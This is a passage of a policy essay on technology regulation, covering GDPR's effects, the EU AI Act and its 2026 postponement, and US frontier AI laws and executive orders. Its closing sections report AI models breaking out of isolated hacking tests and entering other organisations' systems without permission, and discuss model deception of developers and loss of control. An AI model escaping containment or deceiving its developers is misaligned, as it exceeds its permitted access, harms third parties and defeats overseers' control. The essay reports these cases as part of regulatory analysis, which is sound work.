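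Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, disagrees about the cause but not about the gap. European companies account for less than 4 per cent of the value of the world's 70 largest platforms, and American ones for 73 per cent, according to Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*. She attributes this to four other differences:

- **Market size.** Amazon began by selling English-language books to one huge market. A European bookseller faced many languages and many sets of national laws.
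- **Capital.** European start-ups can often raise their first money at home but struggle to find the larger sums they need to grow.
- **Bankruptcy.** Failure costs European founders more, so fewer of them take big risks.
- **Immigration.** By one count that Bradford cites, 55 per cent of America's billion-dollar start-ups have an immigrant founder.

These factors vary between countries as well as within them, so Chander's objection to the usual explanations does not apply to them. The dates also support Bradford's argument. Of the six American giants she lists, Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon predate Section 230, and the first three mostly sell devices, software and chips, for which immunity over users' posts matters little. China produced Alibaba and Tencent under heavy censorship, although its government also kept out many of their American rivals. Chander's argument is much stronger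 for Google's YouTube and for Facebook, which would have been very hard to finance if every upload could lead to a lawsuit.

Public money and regulation also helped the internet grow, which advocates of permissionless innovation tend to overlook. The Defense Department paid for the network from which the internet grew, and the National Science Foundation ran its main American backbone until 1995 and helped fund the Stanford research behind Google. Regulators had also forced telephone companies to let customers plug in other firms' equipment, which came to include modems. That requirement was part of the reason people could start internet businesses without asking permission.

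Europe had its own success in the 1990s with the opposite approach. *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (Meyers and de Streel, 2026) points out that the European Union required mobile networks to use a single standard, GSM, while the United States let several compete. Nokia and Ericsson, which had helped develop GSM, became world leaders in network equipment. Governments can be right to choose a technical standard or to leave an industry alone, so one success of either kind is weak evidence for a general policy.

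### What a stricter law cost

The effects of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) are easier to measure. The EU adopted the law in April 2016 and began enforcing it in May 2018. Companies must have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data, and must let people see, correct and delete the data held about them. Fines can reach 4 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue. Researchers can use the GDPR to study how stricter rules affect new companies, though it came far too late to explain why Google and Facebook are American.

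The most alarming estimate comes from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store every quarter from 2016 to 2019. Between late 2017 and the end of 2018, the number of apps available fell by almost a million, or about a third, from 2.8 million. The rate at which new apps appeared fell by 47 per cent.

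The apps that disappeared mostly had few users, so Janßen and colleagues worry more about the ones that nobody launched. Their reasoning depends on how well developers can predict which apps will succeed. With perfect prediction, higher costs would discourage only apps that would have failed, but if developers couldn't predict success at all, halving the number of new apps would also halve the number of hits. The data looked closer to the second case, because the number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much as the total. From this the researchers estimated that consumers would eventually lose about 32 per cent of the benefit they got from apps, not counting any benefit from better privacy.

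A serious problem with the study is that it had hardly any unaffected apps to use for comparison, because the GDPR covers any company that handles Europeans' data, wherever it is based. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that Google was also removing apps that didn't meet newer technical standards at the time, as it had announced in December 2017. Google's store lost over 116,000 apps on one day in March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and its store lost only about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the law, much as it had before.

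This makes it hard to blame the GDPR for most of the disappearances. The fall in new apps is harder to dismiss, since it also happened on Apple's store, which Google's purge couldn't have affected. But Apple had begun to reject copycat and template apps in 2017, so the fall on both stores doesn't settle the question either. A survey of 650 German developers gives more direct evidence. About one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one they had already developed. These losses are real, but probably much smaller than the headline figures suggest.

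Studies of venture capital have a better comparison group. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared European and American deals between January 2014 and April 2019. According to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), the number of monthly deals in the EU fell by 26 per cent relative to the United States. The fall was 31 per cent for companies that relied heavily on data and 30 per cent for those under three years old.

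The estimate is relative to America, so growth there could look like a fall in Europe. If monthly deals rose from 100 to 120 in America and stayed at 100 in Europe, this method would show a European fall of 17 per cent. Comparing Europe with the rest of the world gave similar results, which makes an American boom a less likely explanation. However, the data cover less than a year after enforcement began, and the effect was largest in the first six months.

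*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, a later paper by Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), separated investors by nationality. EU deals led by American investors fell by about 21 per cent, while those completed by EU investors fell by 13 per cent, which was not statistically significant. Americans also became more likely to join deals alongside Europeans, usually with the European investor in the lead. This looks like a response to uncertainty about an unfamiliar law, because a local partner is better placed than an investor in California to judge whether a start-up complies.

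So the GDPR probably did reduce investment in young European companies, at least for a while. It also failed to create the thriving European industry in privacy technology that lawmakers had hoped for, as Meyers and de Streel note. But it can't account for much of the gap with America. Venture investment in the EU averaged 0.2 per cent of GDP over the past decade, compared with 0.7 per cent in the United States. Even if the law had cut all European venture investment by 26 per cent throughout that decade, undoing the cut would raise the European figure to only

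0.2 ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 0.27 per cent of GDP

That is still well under half the American level.

### Rules that came after the platforms

The light rules of the 1990s also caused harm, which took longer to measure. Some of it was foreseeable. The Framework warned in 1997 that the internet could erode privacy, and in 2000 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found that only about a fifth of busy commercial websites even partly followed all four of its basic privacy principles. The FTC asked Congress for a law, but Congress didn't pass one, and in 2024 Bradford noted that there was still no general federal privacy law. Collingridge's dilemma doesn't explain this, since Congress already knew enough to act.

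Congress could move quickly when it wanted to. The Framework had identified data on children as a particular concern, and 15 months later Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act in the same package as the tax moratorium. The act required companies to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from a child under 13. Most platforms responded by setting a minimum age of 13 and asking for a date of birth, which any child could make up. The act applied to general-audience sites only if they actually knew that a user was under 13, so they had little reason to find out.

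Social media fits Collingridge's argument better. Lawmakers in 1996 were worried about pornography, not recommendation algorithms or endless feeds. Facebook opened in 2004 and had a billion users by 2012. Good evidence of harm came even later and remains disputed. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) compared American colleges that got Facebook at different times and found that students' mental health got worse after it arrived. But a committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2023 that the research did not show that social media had changed adolescent health across the whole population.

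Some governments have begun to regulate without waiting for agreement. Britain proposed new duties for platforms in 2019, passed them in 2023 and began to enforce the main protections for children in July 2025. In December 2025 Australia became the first country to bar under-16s from having accounts on major social media platforms, 21 years after Facebook opened. Companies closed millions of accounts within weeks, though some children got past the age checks.

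Undoing the growth of the platforms has been harder. The FTC let Facebook buy Instagram, which had 13 employees, for $1 billion in 2012. It sued to reverse the purchase in 2020 and lost in November 2025, when a judge ruled that the company, now called Meta, had no monopoly because it competed with TikTok and YouTube. Accelerationists can fairly say that the market dealt with the problem before the courts did. But TikTok and YouTube are also large platforms that recommend videos to teenagers, so competition did little for people who were worried about those recommendations.

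According to Bradford, fear of damaging innovation also slowed reform in the United States. If she is right that light rules were not the main cause of American success, Congress allowed years of avoidable harm to protect innovation from reforms that posed little threat to it.

### Regulatory debt

The United States now has to govern AI without having settled many of the earlier questions. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, borrow the idea of technical debt from software. Programmers in a hurry take shortcuts that make each new feature slower to build, until they have to stop and rebuild. A government builds up *regulatory debt* when it handles new technologies with laws written for other purposes and other industries.

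AI companies train models on data from the web and from data brokers, run them on cloud computers that a few large firms own, and reach customers through search engines and app stores. Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that Congress never properly regulated any of these markets, so a law that covers only frontier models would fail to address much of the problem. They want a new expert agency with power over safety testing, competition and data protection.

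Copying an institution from a better-regulated industry may not work. Several AI executives have praised the idea of a self-regulatory body like FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. But FINRA enforces federal securities laws that go back almost a century, and a government agency supervises it. An AI version would have no comparable laws to enforce and no agency supervising it unless Congress acted first.

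"Never regulated" is a little too strong, given the children's privacy law and the lawsuits against Google and Meta. Outdated laws can also add to the debt, although the metaphor suggests that it comes only from laws Congress failed to pass. An old exemption can fit a new technology as badly as an old restriction does. Congress passed Section 230 for message boards, and it came to protect algorithms that choose what billions of people see. In 2019 a federal judge, Robert Katzmann, wrote that the law now covered activities "undreamt of in 1996" and that Congress might need to reconsider it.

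AI companies may not be covered by this exemption, because Section 230 protects a service from liability for information that somebody else provides, and a chatbot writes its own answers. If courts treat the developer as at least partly responsible for creating those answers, AI companies will have less protection than websites had in the 1990s. That would give them a stronger reason to prevent harm, but lawsuits work only when an injured person can sue and the company can pay.

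### What could be put right afterwards

Many internet harms were at least partly reversible. A platform can change a feature for all its users in a day, because the software runs on its own servers. Europeans can demand that a company delete their data, and governments can fine it or set a higher minimum age. But nobody can recall personal data that has been copied and sold. In Myanmar, people used Facebook to spread hatred of the Rohingya minority before and during the army's attacks of 2017, which drove over 700,000 people out of the country. Facebook admitted the next year that it hadn't done enough to prevent this, and although its moderation has improved since then, the deaths can't be reversed.

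Many current worries about AI, such as fraud, fake images and children becoming attached to chatbots, resemble the internet's problems. A company that runs a model on its own servers can correct mistakes much as internet companies can, so it is reasonable to start with few rules and add more as harms appear. This approach works less well for models whose weights anyone can download.

The internet is a poor guide to the risk of losing control of AI. Its harms built up over two decades while legislatures, courts and companies kept working, so even a very slow government could eventually respond. Safety-oriented writers fear a failure that would leave nobody able to respond, and the experience of the 1990s provides no evidence of how likely that is.

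Even for ordinary harms, a government that copied the 1990s approach would do well to decide in advance when to review self-regulation and what would count as failure. The Framework promised to reconsider self-regulation if it failed to protect privacy, but it set no date and didn't define failure. When the FTC reported three years later that self-regulation wasn't working, nothing obliged Congress to act.

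## The European Union's AI Act and its 2026 postponement

The European Union tried to regulate AI in advance, whereas Congress waited for the internet's harms to appear and then mostly failed to act. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Act, a single law for AI in almost every industry, came into force in August 2024. But its longest list of duties won't apply until December 2027, because the EU postponed it in July 2026, six days before it was due to start.

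### Sorting AI by its use

The Act bans a few uses of AI, such as scoring people on their social behaviour or reading employees' emotions from their faces. The next tier covers high-risk systems. Some are safety components in products the EU already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices. Others help decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place, or assess how likely an offender is to reoffend. Developers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, check their training data, keep technical records and make sure a human can oversee the system.

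Below that, companies mainly have to disclose their use of AI, for instance by telling people when they are talking to a chatbot. The Act leaves alone most other AI, such as spam filters.

ChatGPT didn't fit this scheme because people use it for thousands of things. National governments and the European Parliament therefore added a chapter on general-purpose models, which negotiators settled in December 2023. Developers of these models must document them and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

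### The computing threshold

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 300 billion parameters and 6 trillion tokens needs about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, so it falls just above the line.

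Computing power is a convenient measure because a developer can calculate it before anyone tests the model. The law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo objects in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that only a few frontier developers can say with confidence whether a model crosses the threshold. That isn't a very serious problem, since a training run this large costs tens of millions of dollars, and a company that spends that much knows roughly how much computing power it has bought.

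A more serious problem is that the threshold doesn't count the computing power a model uses when it answers. Bengio and colleagues found that improvements increasingly come from techniques developers apply after initial training, such as letting a model work through intermediate steps before answering.

The Chinese company DeepSeek showed the effect in January 2025, less than six months after the Act came into force. Its R1 model roughly matched OpenAI's o1, then one of the best reasoning models, on several tests of maths and coding. R1 was built on a model that used 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula, training that model took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold, and the extra training in reasoning added comparatively little.

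More models also cross the threshold as computing gets cheaper, including some no longer near the frontier. The research group Epoch AI had counted over 30 models above the threshold by mid-2025.

The Act provides ways to address both problems. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and a developer above it can argue that its model doesn't pose one. But developers must notify the Commission only when a model crosses the threshold, so the Commission has to notice smaller models itself.

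The chapter on general-purpose models was started later than the rest of the law, but its duties applied before those on high-risk uses. They took effect in August 2025, 33 months after ChatGPT's release, and the Commission could fine developers a year later. The duties on high-risk uses were in the original proposal but will apply more than six and a half years after it.

### Why the standards ran late

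The Act requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate and secure but doesn't specify how accurate or secure. It leaves those details to two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. A company that follows one of their officially recognised standards gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities assume it meets the legal requirements that the standard covers.

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, over a year before the Act was published, and wanted them by April 2025. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the standards bodies missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. The committee's slides, in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), put the second deadline in August 2026, but most of the standards weren't ready by then either. The first standard, on companies' quality management, took effect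 on 14 October 2026 (Digital Policy Alert gives its adoption date as 12 July). The others were still in development.

One reason was the size of the committee. Company representatives, researchers and consumer groups from more than 20 countries took part, and many had never drafted a standard before. They had to reach consensus on documents meant to work equally well in hospitals, schools and police stations.

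The standards specialist Adam Leon Smith adds that the Commission was asking for standards in areas with no state of the art. A committee writing a standard for lifts can largely record how good engineers already build them, but nobody has comparable experience in proving that hiring software is fair enough.

In October 2025 the standards bodies took what they called exceptional measures. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If public consultation on a draft went well, the bodies would skip the final vote and save any remaining comments for the next edition. They hoped to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. The Commission must then check each standard before that standard can give companies the presumption of conformity.

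A company can comply without a standard, but it has to work out its own method and hope that the authorities accept it. This costs more and may require an outside assessor. Smith gives the example of wireless devices, whose makers mostly had to plan for expensive outside assessments until the EU recognised a cybersecurity standard in 2025. AI that identifies people by their faces could run into the same problem, and few assessors are qualified.

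But Laura Caroli, who worked on the Act's negotiation for the Parliament, argues in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* (2025) that the standards get too much of the blame. She points out that standards are voluntary. The law can't work without national authorities to enforce it, though, and many governments had been slow to set them up.

### The campaign for a delay

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be none. In September Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister who had written an influential report on Europe's economy, said the high-risk duties should wait until their drawbacks were better understood. France and Germany called for a one-year delay in November. The next day the Commission proposed a postponement as part of a wider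 package, the Digital Omnibus.

The European Commission argued that missing standards and delays in setting up national authorities could significantly raise the cost of compliance. This was true, although some of the governments asking for more time had helped cause the problem.

Civil liberties groups opposed the package, and Caroli reported that the Socialists, the Greens and the liberal group Renew Europe reacted strongly to leaked drafts. The trade publication Verdict reported that critics feared the delay would put market speed ahead of people's rights and leave enforcement uneven across the EU. The campaign group The Good Lobby argued that the package might have made the rules even more complicated.

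Caroli also spotted a bad incentive in the proposal. The high-risk duties would have started some months after the Commission declared the standards ready, or on a fixed final date if that came first. Companies help write the standards, so those that wanted more time would have had a reason to work slowly. Lawmakers removed this incentive by keeping only the final dates.

She also worried about timing. The Commission could have proposed the postponement separately, which might have taken only a couple of months to pass. Instead, it bundled the postponement with contentious changes, and if negotiations had overrun, the old duties would have applied briefly before the EU suspended them. Parliament approved the package on 16 June 2026 and the Council of national governments on 29 June. It came into force on 27 July, after companies had spent eight months unsure whether to prepare for the August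 deadline.

### What the Omnibus changed

| Part of the Act | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Original list of banned uses | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on "nudification" apps | None | 2 December 2026 |

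Parliament and the Council softened some of the Commission's other proposals. The Commission had wanted to drop companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI, but the final law keeps a weaker version. The Commission had also wanted to let developers skip registering systems they consider exempt from the high-risk rules. Developers must still register these systems, but they provide seven pieces of information instead of nine.

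Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the delay also exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before the new date, unless their design changes significantly. For example, a company that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same version to new customers for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Most software changes often, so many systems will lose the exemption, but companies may now have a reason to put off major improvements. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

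Around the start of 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, produced large numbers of sexualised images of women, and some of children. Lawmakers then added a ban on nudification apps, which make fake nude images of real people, to the Commission's proposal. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. It applies to systems designed to produce either kind of material, and to any other system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it if the developer hasn't taken reasonable precautions. Developers may still build models that are technically capable of producing it.

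The ban took effect less than a year after the Grok scandal (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Raposo, who is scathing about the rest of the Omnibus, calls the ban a good rule that closes a real gap. It was easier to write than the high-risk rules because nearly everyone could recognise the harm and few legitimate businesses depended on causing it.

### Did the ratchet slip?

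The postponement contradicts the claim that rules never loosen. The EU put off the largest part of a flagship law within eight months of the Commission proposing the delay, and no court or new scientific finding forced it to. It also permanently relaxed some duties. Smaller companies can use simpler paperwork, and AI in machinery will mostly come under the separate law on machines.

A believer in the ratchet can fairly reply that the main requirements are still there, as the European Parliament's press release about the vote, *AI Act* (2026), emphasises. The law firm Steptoe notes that the existing bans and the duties on general-purpose models continue. The EU even added to the law. It introduced the new ban and gave the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, more power to inspect and fine companies.

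Postponing a duty is also easier than removing one that people are used to. No official had yet enforced the high-risk rules, and no patient or job applicant had come to rely on them. Europe's rules for genetically modified crops, by contrast, had been in force for decades before lawmakers exempted some edited plants. So the Omnibus is better evidence that the EU can loosen a rule before it takes effect than afterwards.

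The EU postponed its rules on hiring software because it hadn't finished its own preparations, not because it had found the software to be safer than it had thought. That should worry safety-oriented writers, because the EU could postpone a rule on dangerous models for the same reason.

Nobody knows how much harm the delay will cause. The Commission called the changes technical and didn't carry out an impact assessment. People rejected for a job or a loan by faulty software will rarely find out why, so they are nearly as hard to identify as patients who die waiting for a drug. But companies could easily say what compliance would cost them.

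### Were the rules aimed at the wrong target?

A different complaint is that early AI rules will make safety worse by focusing people on the wrong problems. The LessWrong post *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* argues this through four short stories.

In the first, a safety researcher called Alice suspects that her company's new model has dangerous abilities that nobody has found. Her manager makes her work on something else. The model is slightly worse at recognising people with facial tattoos or heavy piercings, and the regulator won't approve it until she fixes this. Everyone knows that the rules are out of date, but Alice will lose her job if she ignores them.

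In one of the other stories, a regulator gives computing power to defence contractors, whose requests fit its forms, and refuses a small laboratory doing harmless safety research. In another, a harsh American ban drives AI development to countries that care less about safety. In a third, licensing rules eliminate freely available models, leaving a few giant companies in control. The post presents these as patterns rather than predictions, and some are incompatible with one another, but according to the post, more than one can be expected if governments regulate AI heavily.

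Alice's story fits the 2021 proposal fairly well. The proposal's heaviest duties concerned bias, record-keeping and human oversight in particular uses, and it had no rules for the models that now worry people most. If negotiators had finished two years earlier, the EU would probably have passed the law without such rules. Slow lawmaking helped in this case, because ChatGPT appeared while the text could still be changed.

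The final Act fits the story less well. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that developers can use to show they are meeting their duties on general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable models who follow it must assess four dangers: help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control. These are close to what Alice wanted to investigate. The code is voluntary and Meta refused to sign it, but it probably helps safety researchers at the other frontier companies more than it hinders them.

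The high-risk duties also fall largely on other businesses. A company that sells software for sorting job applications usually has no team studying whether AI could escape human control, so making it check for bias takes little away from that work. Bias was already a problem when the Commission wrote its proposal. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* cites a 2020 Dutch court ruling against SyRI, which the government used to look for welfare fraud in poor neighbourhoods without explaining how it worked. The high-risk tier is a poor defence against extinction, but it was mostly meant for harms like this one.

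The EU doesn't ration computing power and exempts models built only for research, so the story about small laboratories doesn't describe the Act either. The worry about giant companies is more plausible. Raposo argues that uncertain rules favour whoever has the most lawyers, money and time. The Act gives small companies some relief, but simpler forms don't help a company much if it doesn't know which rules apply to it.

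### How well the Act's means of revision have worked

Defenders say the Act was designed to change. The paper that cites the Dutch case presents the Act as an answer to Collingridge's dilemma, early enough to prevent harm but flexible enough to adapt. The Act has several mechanisms for adapting.

The fastest is the delegated act, which lets the Commission change certain details without a new law. It can raise or lower the computing threshold or add to the list of high-risk uses. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. In a 2023 essay for Verfassungsblog, Emborg favoured a broader version that would also have let the Commission add new areas of use. The final Act allows new uses only within the existing areas, so covering a danger in any other area still requires a full amendment.

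The Commission has made little use of this speed where it would help most. In September 2026, two years after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, the threshold was still 10²⁵ operations. Lowering it wouldn't solve the whole problem, because it would then cover many harmless models too. But the Commission could also have used its existing power under the Act to add other measures of capability.

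The Act also requires regular reviews of the banned uses, but the nudification ban began with lawmakers reacting to the Grok scandal. The Commission can't add bans by delegated act, so each new one requires amending the law. Lawmakers moved quickly partly because the Omnibus was already going through Parliament, and there may be no suitable bill in progress when the next unexpected harm appears.

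A third mechanism is the regulatory sandbox, in which a company tests a new system under an official's supervision. Officials learn about the technology, and the company learns what the law requires. Spain opened one early, but the Omnibus moved the deadline for other countries from August 2026 to August 2027. Raposo doubts that many companies will want to take part. A company that follows the agreed plan in good faith avoids fines, but it's still liable for any harm it causes. Because of the delay, many officials will have only a few months of experience with sandboxes before the high-risk duties begin.

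Caroli asks how anyone can know that the postponed rules will still make sense in two years if AI moves too fast for regulators, as European politicians keep saying. The Omnibus added AI agents to the list of technologies that outside assessors can qualify to examine, but it left most of the high-risk requirements unchanged, so they will be even older when they apply.

The EU can revise an AI law in months when a deadline is close and companies are complaining. But the computing threshold has no deadline, and developers whose models fall below it have no reason to complain. An expiry date would at least force the Commission to reconsider the number, just as Congress must renew American drug fees every five years or let them lapse.

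## The United States: state laws and federal improvisation

The United States had no general AI law to postpone. States wrote narrow laws, politicians in Washington tried to override those laws, and in 2026 the Trump administration began to influence, model by model, what companies could release. This was an odd role for the administration because President Trump had revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety on his first day back in office, and the law firm Paul Weiss describes federal policy over the following year as "totally hands-off".

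### SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, the first serious attempt by an American legislature to regulate frontier models. The final version covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million. That is ten times the EU's computing threshold, and no released model was known to have reached it. The developer of such a model would have had to:

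- follow a written safety plan and be able to shut the model down completely
- assess whether it could help cause mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage, for instance through a biological weapon or a cyberattack
- keep it off the market if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026
- report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours

The state's attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. After amendments in August, the state could in most cases seek penalties only once harm had happened or was imminent.

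Supporters included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Elon Musk. They pointed out that the leading companies had already promised governments that they would do most of this testing. A company can drop a promise when a competitor gets ahead, so the bill would have protected careful developers from careless rivals. The cost also looked small compared with that of a $100 million training run.

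OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. Their most serious objection was that it could discourage developers from publishing model weights. The original developer would have stayed responsible for modified versions unless someone else had spent over $10 million on the modification. Meta had no way to monitor what others did with its published weights, and might have concluded that it was safer to stop publishing them. A supporter could reply that a developer should hesitate before publishing something it can never recall. But the bill would have required developers to predict misuse by strangers, using tests that were still primitive.

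OpenAI also argued that safety rules for frontier models should come from the federal government. That argument was reasonable in 2024, but it looks weaker after two more years without a federal law.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, but he thought a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. DeepSeek's R1, which appeared less than four months later, supported his point about size. Yet the law he signed a year after the veto uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. He therefore probably objected less to which models the bill covered than to what it would have required of their developers.

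### The narrower laws that followed

That law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and publish a report on each new frontier model. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law protects employees who report dangers, and a violation can cost a company up to $1 million. But it doesn't require companies to get outside audits or to hold back a model that is too risky.

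New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul got legislators to replace much of the text with rules close to California's, but with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The act applies from January 2027. In the spring of 2026, the Illinois legislature passed a third frontier safety bill, SB 315, shortly before federal lawmakers released their own draft, as FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* recounts.

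In both California and New York, the first version of the legislation included a duty to prevent harm, but the final version mostly requires disclosure. Helen Toner prefers disclosure requirements. They suit a field where nobody yet knows which precautions work, because regulators can compare the published plans.

But a disclosure law's value depends on what it requires companies to disclose. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer can also count, but only if it occurs outside tests designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. A model that escaped from a test and broke into another company's computers, without hurting anyone, might not qualify. SB 1047 defined incidents more broadly, to include a model acting on its own in ways that made a critical harm more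 likely. The difference seemed technical in 2025, before model escapes became the main AI safety story of 2026.

### The fight over preemption

Many AI companies dislike state laws because they could face 50 different sets of rules. They have asked Congress for preemption, meaning a national law that overrides state laws.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The ban was in a budget bill over a thousand pages long, and Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she hadn't known it was there. The Senate tied the ban to federal broadband money and considered shortening it to five years. On 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

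The states had less support than the vote suggests. Ted Cruz, the ban's leading advocate in the Senate, voted to remove it once he knew he had lost. Some senators wanted to keep specific state laws, such as Tennessee's protection for musicians whose voices AI can imitate. Still, the ban would have removed state rules without adding federal ones, and few senators wanted to defend that in public.

Trump signed an executive order that December, after Congress had declined a second time to ban state AI laws. A fact sheet archived by the American Presidency Project says he "Ensures a National Policy Framework" for AI. Because a president can't repeal state laws, the order directed the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funding. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act about a week later.

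Proposals in Congress to preempt state AI laws then narrowed further. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that these could include three state laws on frontier developers. Unlike the 2025 ban, the draft included federal rules to replace the state laws. A Senate draft in September also combined new federal powers with an override of state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). By December, none of the three main proposals in Congress would override stronger state laws.

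The argument about 50 sets of rules is fairly weak for frontier models. New York copied much of California's SB 53, whose main duties apply only to companies with over $500 million in revenue, and a company that size can afford to send similar reports to two states. The argument is stronger for laws that affect small businesses, such as Colorado's 2024 law on AI in hiring and other important decisions. Colorado postponed that law before it took effect, and the EU later postponed its own rules on hiring software.

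### A voluntary order and a ban ten days later

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. White House officials began to discuss checking such models before release. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested a licence modelled on drug approval, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, but the industry and other officials objected. A later draft order asked companies to give the government access to new models up to 90 days before release. On 2 June Trump signed a milder version, Executive Order 14409.

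The process the order set out is roughly this:

1. National security agencies build a classified test of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks.
2. A developer may ask whether its unreleased model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model.
4. The developer, the government and those partners use the time to protect important computer systems from attacks the model could make possible.

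The order ruled out mandatory licensing. OpenAI promised to take part, and Anthropic praised the order. According to an analysis in Lawfare, the framework can't compel companies, but its terms didn't exist yet. A company that cooperated early could hope to influence them, which may explain the support.

*Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, on the forum LessWrong, rejects the disclaimer and calls the scheme a mandatory licence in practice. It still prefers 30 days to 90, because 90 days is longer than a product cycle at a frontier company. By contrast, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought the order was a sound basis for regulation but should have been mandatory.

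Events soon supported the first reading. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to stop foreigners from using Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew both models and restored them on 1 July (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026). American export rules can treat sharing technology with a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export. A company that sells online to millions of people can't easily check everyone's citizenship, which is probably why Americans lost access too.

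Later that month, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of American companies because the government had asked it to. No law required this, but the government had just taken a competitor's best product off the market, so OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as more than advice.

Groups with quite different politics described the result in the same way, which is stronger evidence than either description alone. The Center for American Progress, which is close to the Democrats, wrote that the framework had become "voluntary" in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from FAI, the market-friendly think tank where Samuel Hammond works, called it a de facto system of involuntary licensing.

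Some safety-oriented writers might welcome what happened. A government saw a possible danger and acted while the model was still new, although the pacing problem is supposed to prevent governments from acting that early. The action worked and was easy to undo because Anthropic hadn't published the models' weights.

### Models that reached outside systems

Developers measure a model's hacking skills by giving it practice targets on computers that they try to isolate from the internet. If the isolation fails, the model may attack a real target while carrying out its task. In the summer of 2026, three leading companies admitted that something like this had happened.

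OpenAI's case became public in July. Anthropic eventually reported four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from a test and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta also disclosed an incident, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

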